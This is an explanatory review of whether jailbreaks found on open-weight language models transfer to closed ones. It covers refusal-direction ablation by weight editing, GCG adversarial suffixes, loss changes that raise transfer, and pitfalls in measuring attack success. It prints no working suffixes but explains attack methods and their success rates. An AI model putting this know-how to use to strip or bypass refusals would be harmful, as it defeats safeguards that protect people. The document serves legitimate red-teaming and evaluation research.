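# Open-weight models as testbeds for attacks on closed models: what transfers and what interpretability tools add

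## What could carry over from an open model to a closed one?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight language model, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A closed model runs on its provider's computers, and outsiders can only send it text and receive text back. Developers train both kinds to refuse harmful requests, but both are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers often search for jailbreaks on an open model (the source model) and then test them on another (the target model). A jailbreak that also works on the target is said to transfer. If attacks transfer reliably from open to closed models, then anything that makes open models easier to analyze also matters for the safety of closed ones. This includes interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what a network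 computes internally. An attack that transfers poorly is mainly a problem for the open model it was found on.

### What an outsider can see

Google's *Gemma 4* announces a family of four open models. Users can download the weights from public sites such as Hugging Face and run even the larger models on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) dates the release to April 2. With the weights, researchers can record every intermediate number the model computes, overwrite those numbers during a run, or permanently edit the weights. They can also calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output (the gradient), and drop the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's text. Users of Google's closed Gemini models can do none of this. They send text and read the replies, and the provider can filter both and replace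 the model at any time.

The line between open and closed models is less clear than the definitions suggest, and "closed" describes only one version of a model at one time. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* lists that model, which the French company Mistral AI released in May 2025, as having closed weights. But Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, pointed out on the day of release that customers could host it themselves on four or more GPUs. By the time Mistral deprecated the model on May 22, 2026, it had released the successor, Medium 3.5, with open weights (Mistral, 2026).

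### How training produces refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. After this stage it can continue text but has no settled habit of refusing requests, which it learns in later training. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), Mistral AI's report on a family of small open models, describes a common sequence for this later training. Developers first fine-tune the model on curated instructions and answers. Then, for each further instruction, the model writes two candidate answers, a separate reward model ranks them, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The report covers instruction-following in general, but the same steps can teach refusal when the curated answers to harmful requests, or the preferred answers in each pair, are refusals.

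What a model learns this way can depend on small details of the format. Chat models wrap the user's text in a template of fixed marker tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the markers that normally follow a harmful instruction, without changing the instruction's wording. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B Instruct and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B Chat, three open models that their developers have since replaced. Researchers control the template on an open model, but the provider normally controls it on a closed chat service, so a closed model can have the same weakness without outsiders being able to exploit it.

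### Activations, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Activations are the vectors of numbers a model computes inside its layers while it processes an input. The 8-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 has 34 layers, and each layer outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A 20-token request therefore produces about 2.8 million numbers, counting only the layer outputs. Each vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and much interpretability research relies on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in that space.

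A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 7B. When asked for three benefits of yoga, the model gave an ordinary list. With one vector added to its activations, it refused the same request on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

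A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train without first choosing a concept to look for. It learns to turn each activation vector into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the vector from the few that are active. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and many have a meaning that people can recognise. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for refusal features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on harmful requests the model refused than on benign requests it answered. In an invented example, a feature active on 90 of 100 refused requests and 5 of 100 answered ones would score 0.85, making it a good candidate for a refusal feature.

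All of these methods need access to a model's activations, so nobody outside the provider can compute a steering vector from a closed model, add one to it, or run an autoencoder on it.

### The refusal direction

The vector behind the yoga example is the refusal direction, and much of the later work on attacks guided by a model's internals builds on it. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each set and subtracted one average from the other:

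$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}} \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here **a** is the activation vector for one instruction at a fixed layer and token position, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of instructions in the two sets.

To illustrate the formula in two dimensions, suppose a toy model gives two harmful requests the activations (4, 4) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 4), and two harmless requests the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 0). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8).

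- *Adding the direction.* The harmless activation (1, 0) becomes (1, 0) + (3, 4) = (4, 4), which is exactly where one of the harmful requests sits. If later layers read refusal off this direction, the model will now refuse.
- *Removing the direction.* Take a new harmful request at (7, 1). Its component along the unit vector is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) leaves (4, −3), whose component along the refusal direction is zero. Whatever else the vector encoded, at right angles to that direction, is untouched.

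Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the direction was removed at every layer, they refused less often, and an automatic classifier marked many of their answers as unsafe. When the direction was added, they also refused harmless instructions. Together, these results support the claim that the direction causes refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

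The same team then made the removal permanent by editing the weights, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the answer as harmful. On 159 requests, the rate was 79.2%, 84.3% and 78.0% for the Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. For Llama 2, the rate depended on the system prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 22.6% with the default prompt and 79.9% without it, while the 70-billion-parameter model's was 4.4% with it and 62.9% without. Anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out, so the higher figures better describe an open model's exposure. The edit barely affected general ability. For the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by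 between 1.0 and 3.5 points.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Arditi and colleagues warned that they might not hold for larger or proprietary systems, and only a closed model's provider can repeat the measurement on it. Arditi and colleagues also left open what the vector represents. It is called the "refusal direction" because of what it does, but the underlying concept might be closer to "harm" or "danger".

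Later work partly answers this but complicates the picture. Zhao and colleagues found two separate signals. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while at the last token of the template they group by whether the model will refuse. To test this causally, the team followed harmless requests with a question whose correct answer was "No", such as whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to a yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a multilingual model, where the change that accompanies refusal is almost at right angles to the harm signal at every layer (absolute cosine at most 0.10).

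More than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction controls refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical. Yet adding any of the 11 raised refusals of both harmful and benign requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removal was more selective, since taking out the safety direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026)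 likewise finds that switching off the autoencoder features aligned with one category in Gemma 2 9B selectively reduces refusal in that category.

Despite these complications, the single direction is still a good first approximation for safety refusals in the open models tested, but that is little reason to assume that two models refuse through the same internal mechanism.

### Text, vectors and explanations

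Several different things can transfer from an open model to a closed one. The most familiar is a text input. One much-studied kind is the adversarial suffix, a string that an automated search produces and an attacker appends to a request to prevent refusal. Anyone who can use a closed model can send it the same text that worked on an open one, without special access, but the text may not have the same effect.

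Researchers disagree about how well established this transfer is. Arditi and colleagues called the transfer of optimised prompts from open to closed models "unclear" in 2024. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, treat transfer as empirically well established and ask why it happens. Their example of transfer between models, however, uses two small open ones, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and suffixes transferred better from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. This result does not establish whether suffixes would transfer to a much larger closed system with filters around it.

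A closed model's interface provides no way to insert an internal object, such as a refusal direction, a steering vector or a set of neurons. Even if it did, the object would first have to be translated into the target's coordinates, which requires the target's activations. The three sizes of Ministral 3 descend from one parent, but they use vectors of 3,072, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers, so a direction from one does not fit into another. If two networks have the same width, the hundredth number in one still need not mean anything like the hundredth number in the other.

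An explanation describes how refusal works in terms general enough to apply beyond the model it came from, without relying on a particular vector or string. For example, Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and found that the ones that transfer tend to push activations strongly away from the model's refusal direction. If this also holds inside a closed model, an attacker could measure this effect on an open model and send the closed one the texts most likely to succeed.

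If an explanation found on open models also holds for a closed model, it can help the closed model's provider more directly than an attacker, because the provider has access to the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues observed that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal largely remains, and they used this to build a detector that measures harmfulness from the activations. Across several kinds of jailbreak, the detector did about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned to flag unsafe content.

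### Which training recipes two models can share

More should carry over from an open model to a closed one when the two have a common origin, but this has to be tested. That requires first knowing what the models share. They may share any of a developer, a base model, a teacher model, a data set and a safety-training method. Developers' statements document some of these far better than others.

Gemma and Gemini models share a developer and research. Google describes Gemma 4 as built from the "same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3", and the report on the first generation, *Gemma* (2024), made a similar claim in its subtitle and thanked the Gemini Safety team among others. These statements do not establish that a Gemma and a Gemini model have common weights, or that they learned to refuse from the same examples. Google also says that Gemma 4 goes through the same "infrastructure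 security protocols" as its proprietary models, but this is a claim about security, not refusal training.

*A common base model.* Mistral AI made the Ministral 3 models by pruning Mistral Small 3.1. Its engineers removed layers, narrowed the rest, trained the smaller network to recover, and repeated the process to get from 24 billion parameters to 14, then 8, then 3 billion. The models are therefore closely related, and Liu and colleagues describe every step. They would suit a controlled experiment, but because Mistral Small 3.1 is also open, they don't link an open model to a closed one.

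*A common teacher, or a teacher and its student.* In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. Ministral 3's teacher during fine-tuning was the closed Mistral Medium 3 (one passage of the report names version 3.1). The student learned from the teacher's logits, the scores behind its probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the teacher's text would. Liu and colleagues also found that a teacher already tuned to human preferences always produced substantially better students than one without that tuning, and that the gain persisted after the student's own preference training. Of the relations listed here, distillation from a closed teacher is the closest documented tie between an open and a closed model, but it shouldn't be assumed for other families. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*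 (2026) notes that Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation but names no teacher, so on that evidence a Gemini teacher is a guess.

An open and a closed model could share a data set or safety-training method, but no developer's statement appears to document such a pair. In the nearest case, Mistral AI trained the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 with the reinforcement-learning recipe from its earlier Magistral models. That recipe was for mathematics, code and general chat, and the report does not connect it with refusal. Looser similarities are easy to find. Arditi and colleagues sorted their 13 models into those aligned by preference optimisation (Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and those aligned by fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi), and found a refusal direction in both groups. Categories this broad can include models whose refusal examples have nothing in common.

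## How is transfer measured, and what distorts the figures?

A transfer test produces a grid of successes and failures, and the same grid can yield very different percentages. Suppose a researcher runs a search on an open model once for each of *N* harmful requests, collects the *N* resulting suffixes and sends them to a closed model. Let *J*(*q*, *x*) be 1 if a judge counts the closed model's answer to request *q* with suffix *x* as harmful, and 0 if not. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, define four success rates on such a grid:

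- *Own request.* The researcher tries each suffix only on the request it came from: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(q_i, x_i)$.
- *Average over all pairs.* Every suffix meets every request: $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j J(q_i, x_j)$.
- *Best single suffix.* The researcher picks the suffix $x^*$ with the most successes on the original requests and applies it to $M$ unseen ones: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_k J(q'_k, x^*)$.
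- *Any of N.* All the suffixes go to each unseen request, and one success is enough: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_k \max_j J(q'_k, x_j)$.

In the invented grid below, suffixes A to D come from requests 1 to 4, and requests 5 to 8 are unseen. Bold marks each suffix's result on the request it came from.

| Request | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
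| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 5 (unseen) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (unseen) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 (unseen) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 (unseen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only suffix B works on its own request, so the own-request rate is 25%. The upper half has 6 successes in 16 pairs, or 37.5%. B has the most successes there, and it works on two of the four unseen requests, or 50%. Each unseen request has at least one suffix that works on it, so the any-of-four rate is 100%. Scoring B on the same requests used to choose it would give 75%.

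Published figures differ just as widely. For ordinary gradient-built suffixes sent to the open model Mistral v0.2, Huang and colleagues report a best transfer rate of 22% when each suffix is used on the request it was built for, and 82% when the best single suffix is used on all 50 requests. A single suffix can do better than suffixes built for each request because the searches are far from optimal. Their results varied a good deal over ten random restarts, so picking the best of 50 suffixes partly means picking the luckiest run. The choice of rate can also erase a difference between attacks. On OpenAI's closed o3-mini, since replaced, the team's refusal-suppressing attack beat an earlier one called SCAV by 66% to 40% with one suffix each, but when success with any of 50 suffixes counted, SCAV was ahead by one request in 50.

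Transfer figures also depend on which model is used to choose the suffix. Trying 50 suffixes on 50 requests takes 2,500 queries, and if those queries go to the closed model, the attacker has tuned the attack on the target. A result shows transfer without such tuning only if the suffix was chosen using the open model alone.

### What the judge counts as success

Few teams can have experts read thousands of answers, so an automatic judge usually scores them. The simplest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success. Safety classifiers check for harmful content, but they can miss harmful help in neutral wording and flag toxic language that gives no practical help.

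Graded judges try to measure how much an answer helps. In StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a language model decides whether the answer refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

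An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5, and a refusal gets 0.

Souly and colleagues checked several judges against 1,361 answers that five people had scored on the same scale. On average, phrase matching gave scores 0.484 higher than the human scores, OpenAI's moderation classifier gave scores 0.161 lower, and StrongREJECT gave scores only 0.012 higher.

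The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. An attack that translates requests into languages with little training data scored 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% by a language model following the StrongREJECT rubric. It ranked first by phrase matching and last by the rubric. When the team read 50 of the answers from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier was sometimes stricter than the rubric, giving an attack based on nested fiction 0% where the rubric gave 37.3%. Nobody had validated that particular rubric judge against human labels in this setting, so its figures can't be treated as ground truth either.

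Current judges still differ in accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as jailbreaks on the first set and 3.9% on the second. StrongREJECT came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were jailbreaks according to the human labels. Both sets are in English, and the teams behind two of the judges built them.

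Such errors distort a low rate far more than a high one, and transfer rates are often low. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Take an invented judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. If an attack truly succeeds 60% of the time on its source model, the judge reports 58%, which is close enough. If it succeeds 5% of the time on the target, the judge reports 14%, and about two thirds of the apparent transfers are mistakes.

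The judge may also make different mistakes on the two models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe style of reply peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Judges can also miss harmful answers. Huang and colleagues warn that their judge missed some written in code or foreign languages, two to three times as often for their own attack as for the attacks they compared it with. Every transfer test compares at least two models, so a team should report the judge's error rates for each.

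### The jailbreak tax

Even a judge that recognises a detailed and convincing answer may not know whether it is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned open Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics. For the closed Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems around harmful topics until the model's own safety training made it refuse. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and measured the share of the original accuracy that was lost, counting only the questions the model answered:

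$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Attacks removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy. In one setting, Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, but an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request reduced that accuracy by 91%, to roughly 8%. Filling the prompt with many example dialogues barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks drew answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeds and how much it reduces accuracy, and larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

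Newer results disagree on that last point. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found an average capability loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. The mix of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement, since 19 of the 28 hide the request in a cipher, which weaker models often fail to decode. The same team found that a gradient-built suffix caused almost no loss on any of the Claude models tested. Older transfer rates that count every non-refusal may therefore overstate what an attacker gained, but the overstatement looks small for suffixes used on recent models.

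### One answer or many

Chat models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each answer is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01, this chance rises from 1% for one try to about 60% for 90 tries. GPT-4 gave varying answers even when the temperature, which controls the randomness, was set to zero.

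*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) sampled ten answers to every input and kept both the mean score and the maximum. An input that produces one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. The mean estimates the score an attacker can expect from a single query, and the maximum estimates the best score from ten attempts.

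Sampling many answers to each request and counting any success can produce a high success rate even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack. With one answer per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 50% by the StrongREJECT rubric and about 42% by an informal manual check. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests on the same model, at a high temperature, and reached 83%. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% in an earlier evaluation with a different judge. They also point out that when Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own method and 31% for a gradient-built suffix in 2023, they were comparing the best of 392 answers from their method with a single answer from the suffix attack.

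An any-of-50 transfer rate has the same weakness, because it gives the target 50 chances to comply. Its proper baseline is the plain request sent 50 times. Repetition also makes a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 92% of the time.

The choice of requests can also distort the figures. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a set that many transfer studies use, ask for bomb-making instructions, so a suffix that happens to suit that topic is counted as a success many times. Other sets include requests that are barely harmful. For example, the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues resampled include one for tips on using adult dating apps. If the target would answer such a request without any attack, its answer counts as a success but is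 not evidence of transfer.

### Moving targets and hidden filters

Another team can repeat a test on an open model years later with identical weights, but a closed model may change without notice during an experiment or before someone tries to replicate it. Souly and colleagues raise this problem for judges that run on a provider's servers, and it applies equally to target models. A lower success rate six months later could mean that the attack never transferred well, or that the provider has since trained the model against it. Recording the exact model version and date helps, as does running the attack and its controls in the same period, in mixed order, so that an unannounced change affects them all.

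The provider may also screen prompts before the model sees them. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's interface for o1 rejected some of their prompts, probably because of an input filter, and they expected higher success rates without it. If a filter blocks a prompt, the test provides no evidence on whether the closed model shares the open model's weakness. A transfer rate that includes blocked prompts therefore describes the risk from the deployed product, but is a poor guide to whether the two models refuse in the same way. Where the interface distinguishes blocked requests from refusals by the model, researchers should count them separately.

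### Controls for attacks guided by internals

When a suffix found using an open model's refusal direction works on a closed model, that doesn't show that the refusal direction helped, because gradient-built suffixes sometimes transfer without it. The most direct control is to run the same search without the refusal direction, using the same starting text, number of runs and number of suffixes sent to the target. Huang and colleagues ran their searches with and without the refusal term, which is most of what this control needs. But they also changed the reply that the search aims for, from a stock opening to what the open model wrote once they had removed its refusal direction. That reply also carries information from the model's internals, so a clean comparison would change one element at a time.

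A claim that transfer comes from shared training also needs a test with an unrelated source model. If suffixes found on a Gemma model work on Gemini, suffixes found on a Llama or Qwen model may work just as well, in which case the common developer doesn't explain the transfer. Angell and colleagues compared 380 pairs of open models and found that strong jailbreaks transferred well even between some models with dissimilar internals. The unrelated source should also be about as easy to attack as the related one. Otherwise the test may only show that one search produced stronger suffixes.

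Some automated searches start with a jailbreak that a person wrote and vary its wording, so some of their success may come from the original prompt, which is easy to overlook. In tests by Huang and colleagues, one such search scored 56% on GPT-4o with no refusal term, against 2% for a gradient search that starts without a hand-written jailbreak. The two methods differ in other ways, so the starting prompt may not account for the whole gap. Sending the original prompt to the target unchanged, with the same number of answers per request and the same judge, would show how often it succeeds without the search.

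## How well do attacks built from gradients alone transfer?

With an open model's weights, an attacker can search for a jailbreak without understanding how the model refuses. The search only requires information about which changes to the text make a compliant reply more likely, and the gradient provides it. The search's success rate on closed models is therefore the baseline for attacks guided by a model's internals.

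Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known search of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG looks for a suffix *x* after which the source model is likely to begin its answer to a harmful request *q* with a fixed agreeable phrase *a*, made up of *k* tokens. It tries to reduce the loss

$$L(x) = -\log p(a \mid q, x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(a_i \mid q, x, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

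where *p* is the probability the model assigns. The loss has no term for activations or for a refusal direction. It relies on the observation that a model which has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer.

### The first results on closed models

Zou and colleagues ran the search three times for their transfer tests. Two runs used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chat model, and the third added two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. Each run produced one suffix, which had to work on 25 requests at once. The team then tested the suffixes on five closed models, all since replaced, using 388 other requests. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

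| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any success among four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

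The suffix found using Vicuna and Guanaco worked on nearly half of the requests to GPT-3.5 and almost none to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues thought the GPT models might be more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, though these results alone can't establish this.

The higher figures somewhat overstate how well the attacks transfer. In the last row, the attack had up to four chances per request, because the team tried the three suffixes and a fourth made by joining them. PaLM-2 also produced eight answers to each input, and any of them could count, so the attack had up to 32 chances against it. GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without any attack. The paper's introduction gives a rate of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which matches neither column.

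A more basic weakness is that the whole table depends on three searches. Adding Guanaco seems to have raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. With so few suffixes, either change could be due to chance variation in a single run. The results show that a suffix found using gradients can transfer to a closed model, which was new in 2023, but they give little evidence of how often a fresh search would produce one that does.

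### Open models that resisted

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) examined that question on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* ("trigger" is their word for a suffix). They used three of Zou and colleagues' combinations of source models and ran three searches on each. They measured how many percentage points a suffix added to the success rate of the plain request, and they judged success with the classifier Llama Guard instead of phrase matching. The suffixes had some effect on MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B. The mean gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B.

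Developers had trained the three most resistant families (Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling) with preference optimisation, while most of the vulnerable models had only learned to imitate example answers. To test whether imitation can pass on robustness, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The copy learned to refuse plain requests, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of them on average across five benchmarks, but it did not learn to withstand suffixes. A search run directly on it succeeded within the first few steps, while the original resisted for much longer.

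They concluded that preference-trained models are extremely hard to jailbreak with GCG, even when the search runs on the model itself. Suffixes found on Llama 2 13B Chat added an average of only 4 points on that model, and suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions in either direction. Later measurements also differ widely between models. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper about a defence, direct GCG attacks succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 77% of requests to a Mistral model.

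The training method doesn't explain everything. Suffixes also failed on OpenChat 3.5, which had no preference training for safety. Some of the resistance may also reflect a weak search. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and many searches on preference-trained models had not produced a single harmful answer by then. *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models, reports direct GCG success rates of 31.8% and 30.2% on the same two Llama 2 models. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find a transferable suffix for these models, not that none exists. The published version of their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title and describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

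Meade and colleagues, whose findings are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues, reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They didn't draw firm conclusions from either result, since undisclosed changes or filters could have affected both.

The leading closed models are probably much larger than the open ones in these tests, and the evidence conflicts on whether size alone protects a model. *HarmBench* found no relation between size and robustness within six model families, but large differences between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeds less often on larger open models. That comparison used attacks run directly on each model, so larger models may just be harder to search. A model that resists direct attack can still be a good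 source of attacks that transfer. In the two-model test by Ball and colleagues, the better source, Llama 3.2, was also the better-aligned model.

### What the search asks for

A lower loss on the source model does not always mean better transfer. When Zou and colleagues tracked one search for an adversarial suffix, success on closed models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. They took this as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

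In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor transfer to the loss function. Of all the inputs that jailbreak a model, GCG searches only for those that make it begin its response with a prescribed phrase, and Yang and colleagues argue that these inputs often work only on that model.

Suppose, for example, that one suffix makes the source model comply 90% of the time, but the model usually opens with other words, so the prescribed phrase has a probability of only 0.02. The loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. A second suffix raises the phrase's probability to 0.5, for a loss of about 0.7, but the model often refuses after producing the phrase. GCG will select the second suffix because its loss is lower, although the first is the better jailbreak. The loss also counts every token of the phrase, including punctuation and formatting near the end, where models differ.

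Yang and colleagues relaxed these two requirements separately and together. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the source model, tested on 200 requests, and ran each version of the search three times. The seven targets were five open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4. All figures are mean success rates in per cent.

| Search objective | Source model | Average of seven targets | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
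|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 31.5 | 18.4 | 46.8 | 5.8 |
| Last tokens relaxed | 25.8 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 1.3 |
| Fixed opening relaxed | 51.0 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 10.7 |
| Both relaxed | 85.2 | 50.3 | 72.2 | 13.5 |

Nearly all of the gain in transfer came from relaxing the fixed opening. Relaxing the last tokens helped only once the fixed opening had also been relaxed. The pattern was similar with Llama 2 7B as the source, and the average rose from 20.5% to 49.9%.

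These results weaken the case that preference-trained models are inherently hard to attack, since the source model's own rate rose from 31.5% to 85.2% without any change to the model. However, they explain poor transfer much better for weak targets than for strong ones. On Vicuna 7B the rate rose from 17.8% to 88.2%, but on Gemma 7B it rose only from 0.3% to 10.7%, and on GPT-4 the improved attack still failed on more than 85% of requests. The two attacks also differ in more than the loss, because Yang and colleagues added guidance in ordinary language to the prompt to relax the fixed opening. Their main comparison does not test that guidance without a gradient search, so some of the improvement may come from the added words rather than a better search.

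### Strings against ordinary language

The 2023 experiments had already hinted that the wording of a request can matter as much as the suffix. When their suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, after which nearly all of them worked. Gibberish can also hinder an attack. When the joined suffix was too long, GPT-4 often asked what the user meant, and in an example from Yang and colleagues it described the input as jumbled.

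In Huang and colleagues' test on GPT-4o, a search starting from a hand-written jailbreak far outdid a plain gradient search. This is one of the clearer comparisons because both searches ran on open models. Many others compare a transferred string with a method that can query the target. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) includes such a comparison for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. Transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31.3% of requests. PAIR and TAP, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in readable language and checks how the target responds, reached 41.0% and 43.3%. Their lead of 10 to 12 points may come from the feedback rather than the readable language. Ordinary language clearly doesn't guarantee transfer, since a fixed set of jailbreaks written by people succeeded only 4.3% of the time, less than the 16.3% for plain requests with no attack added. That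 16.3% also accounts for about half of the suffixes' apparent success.

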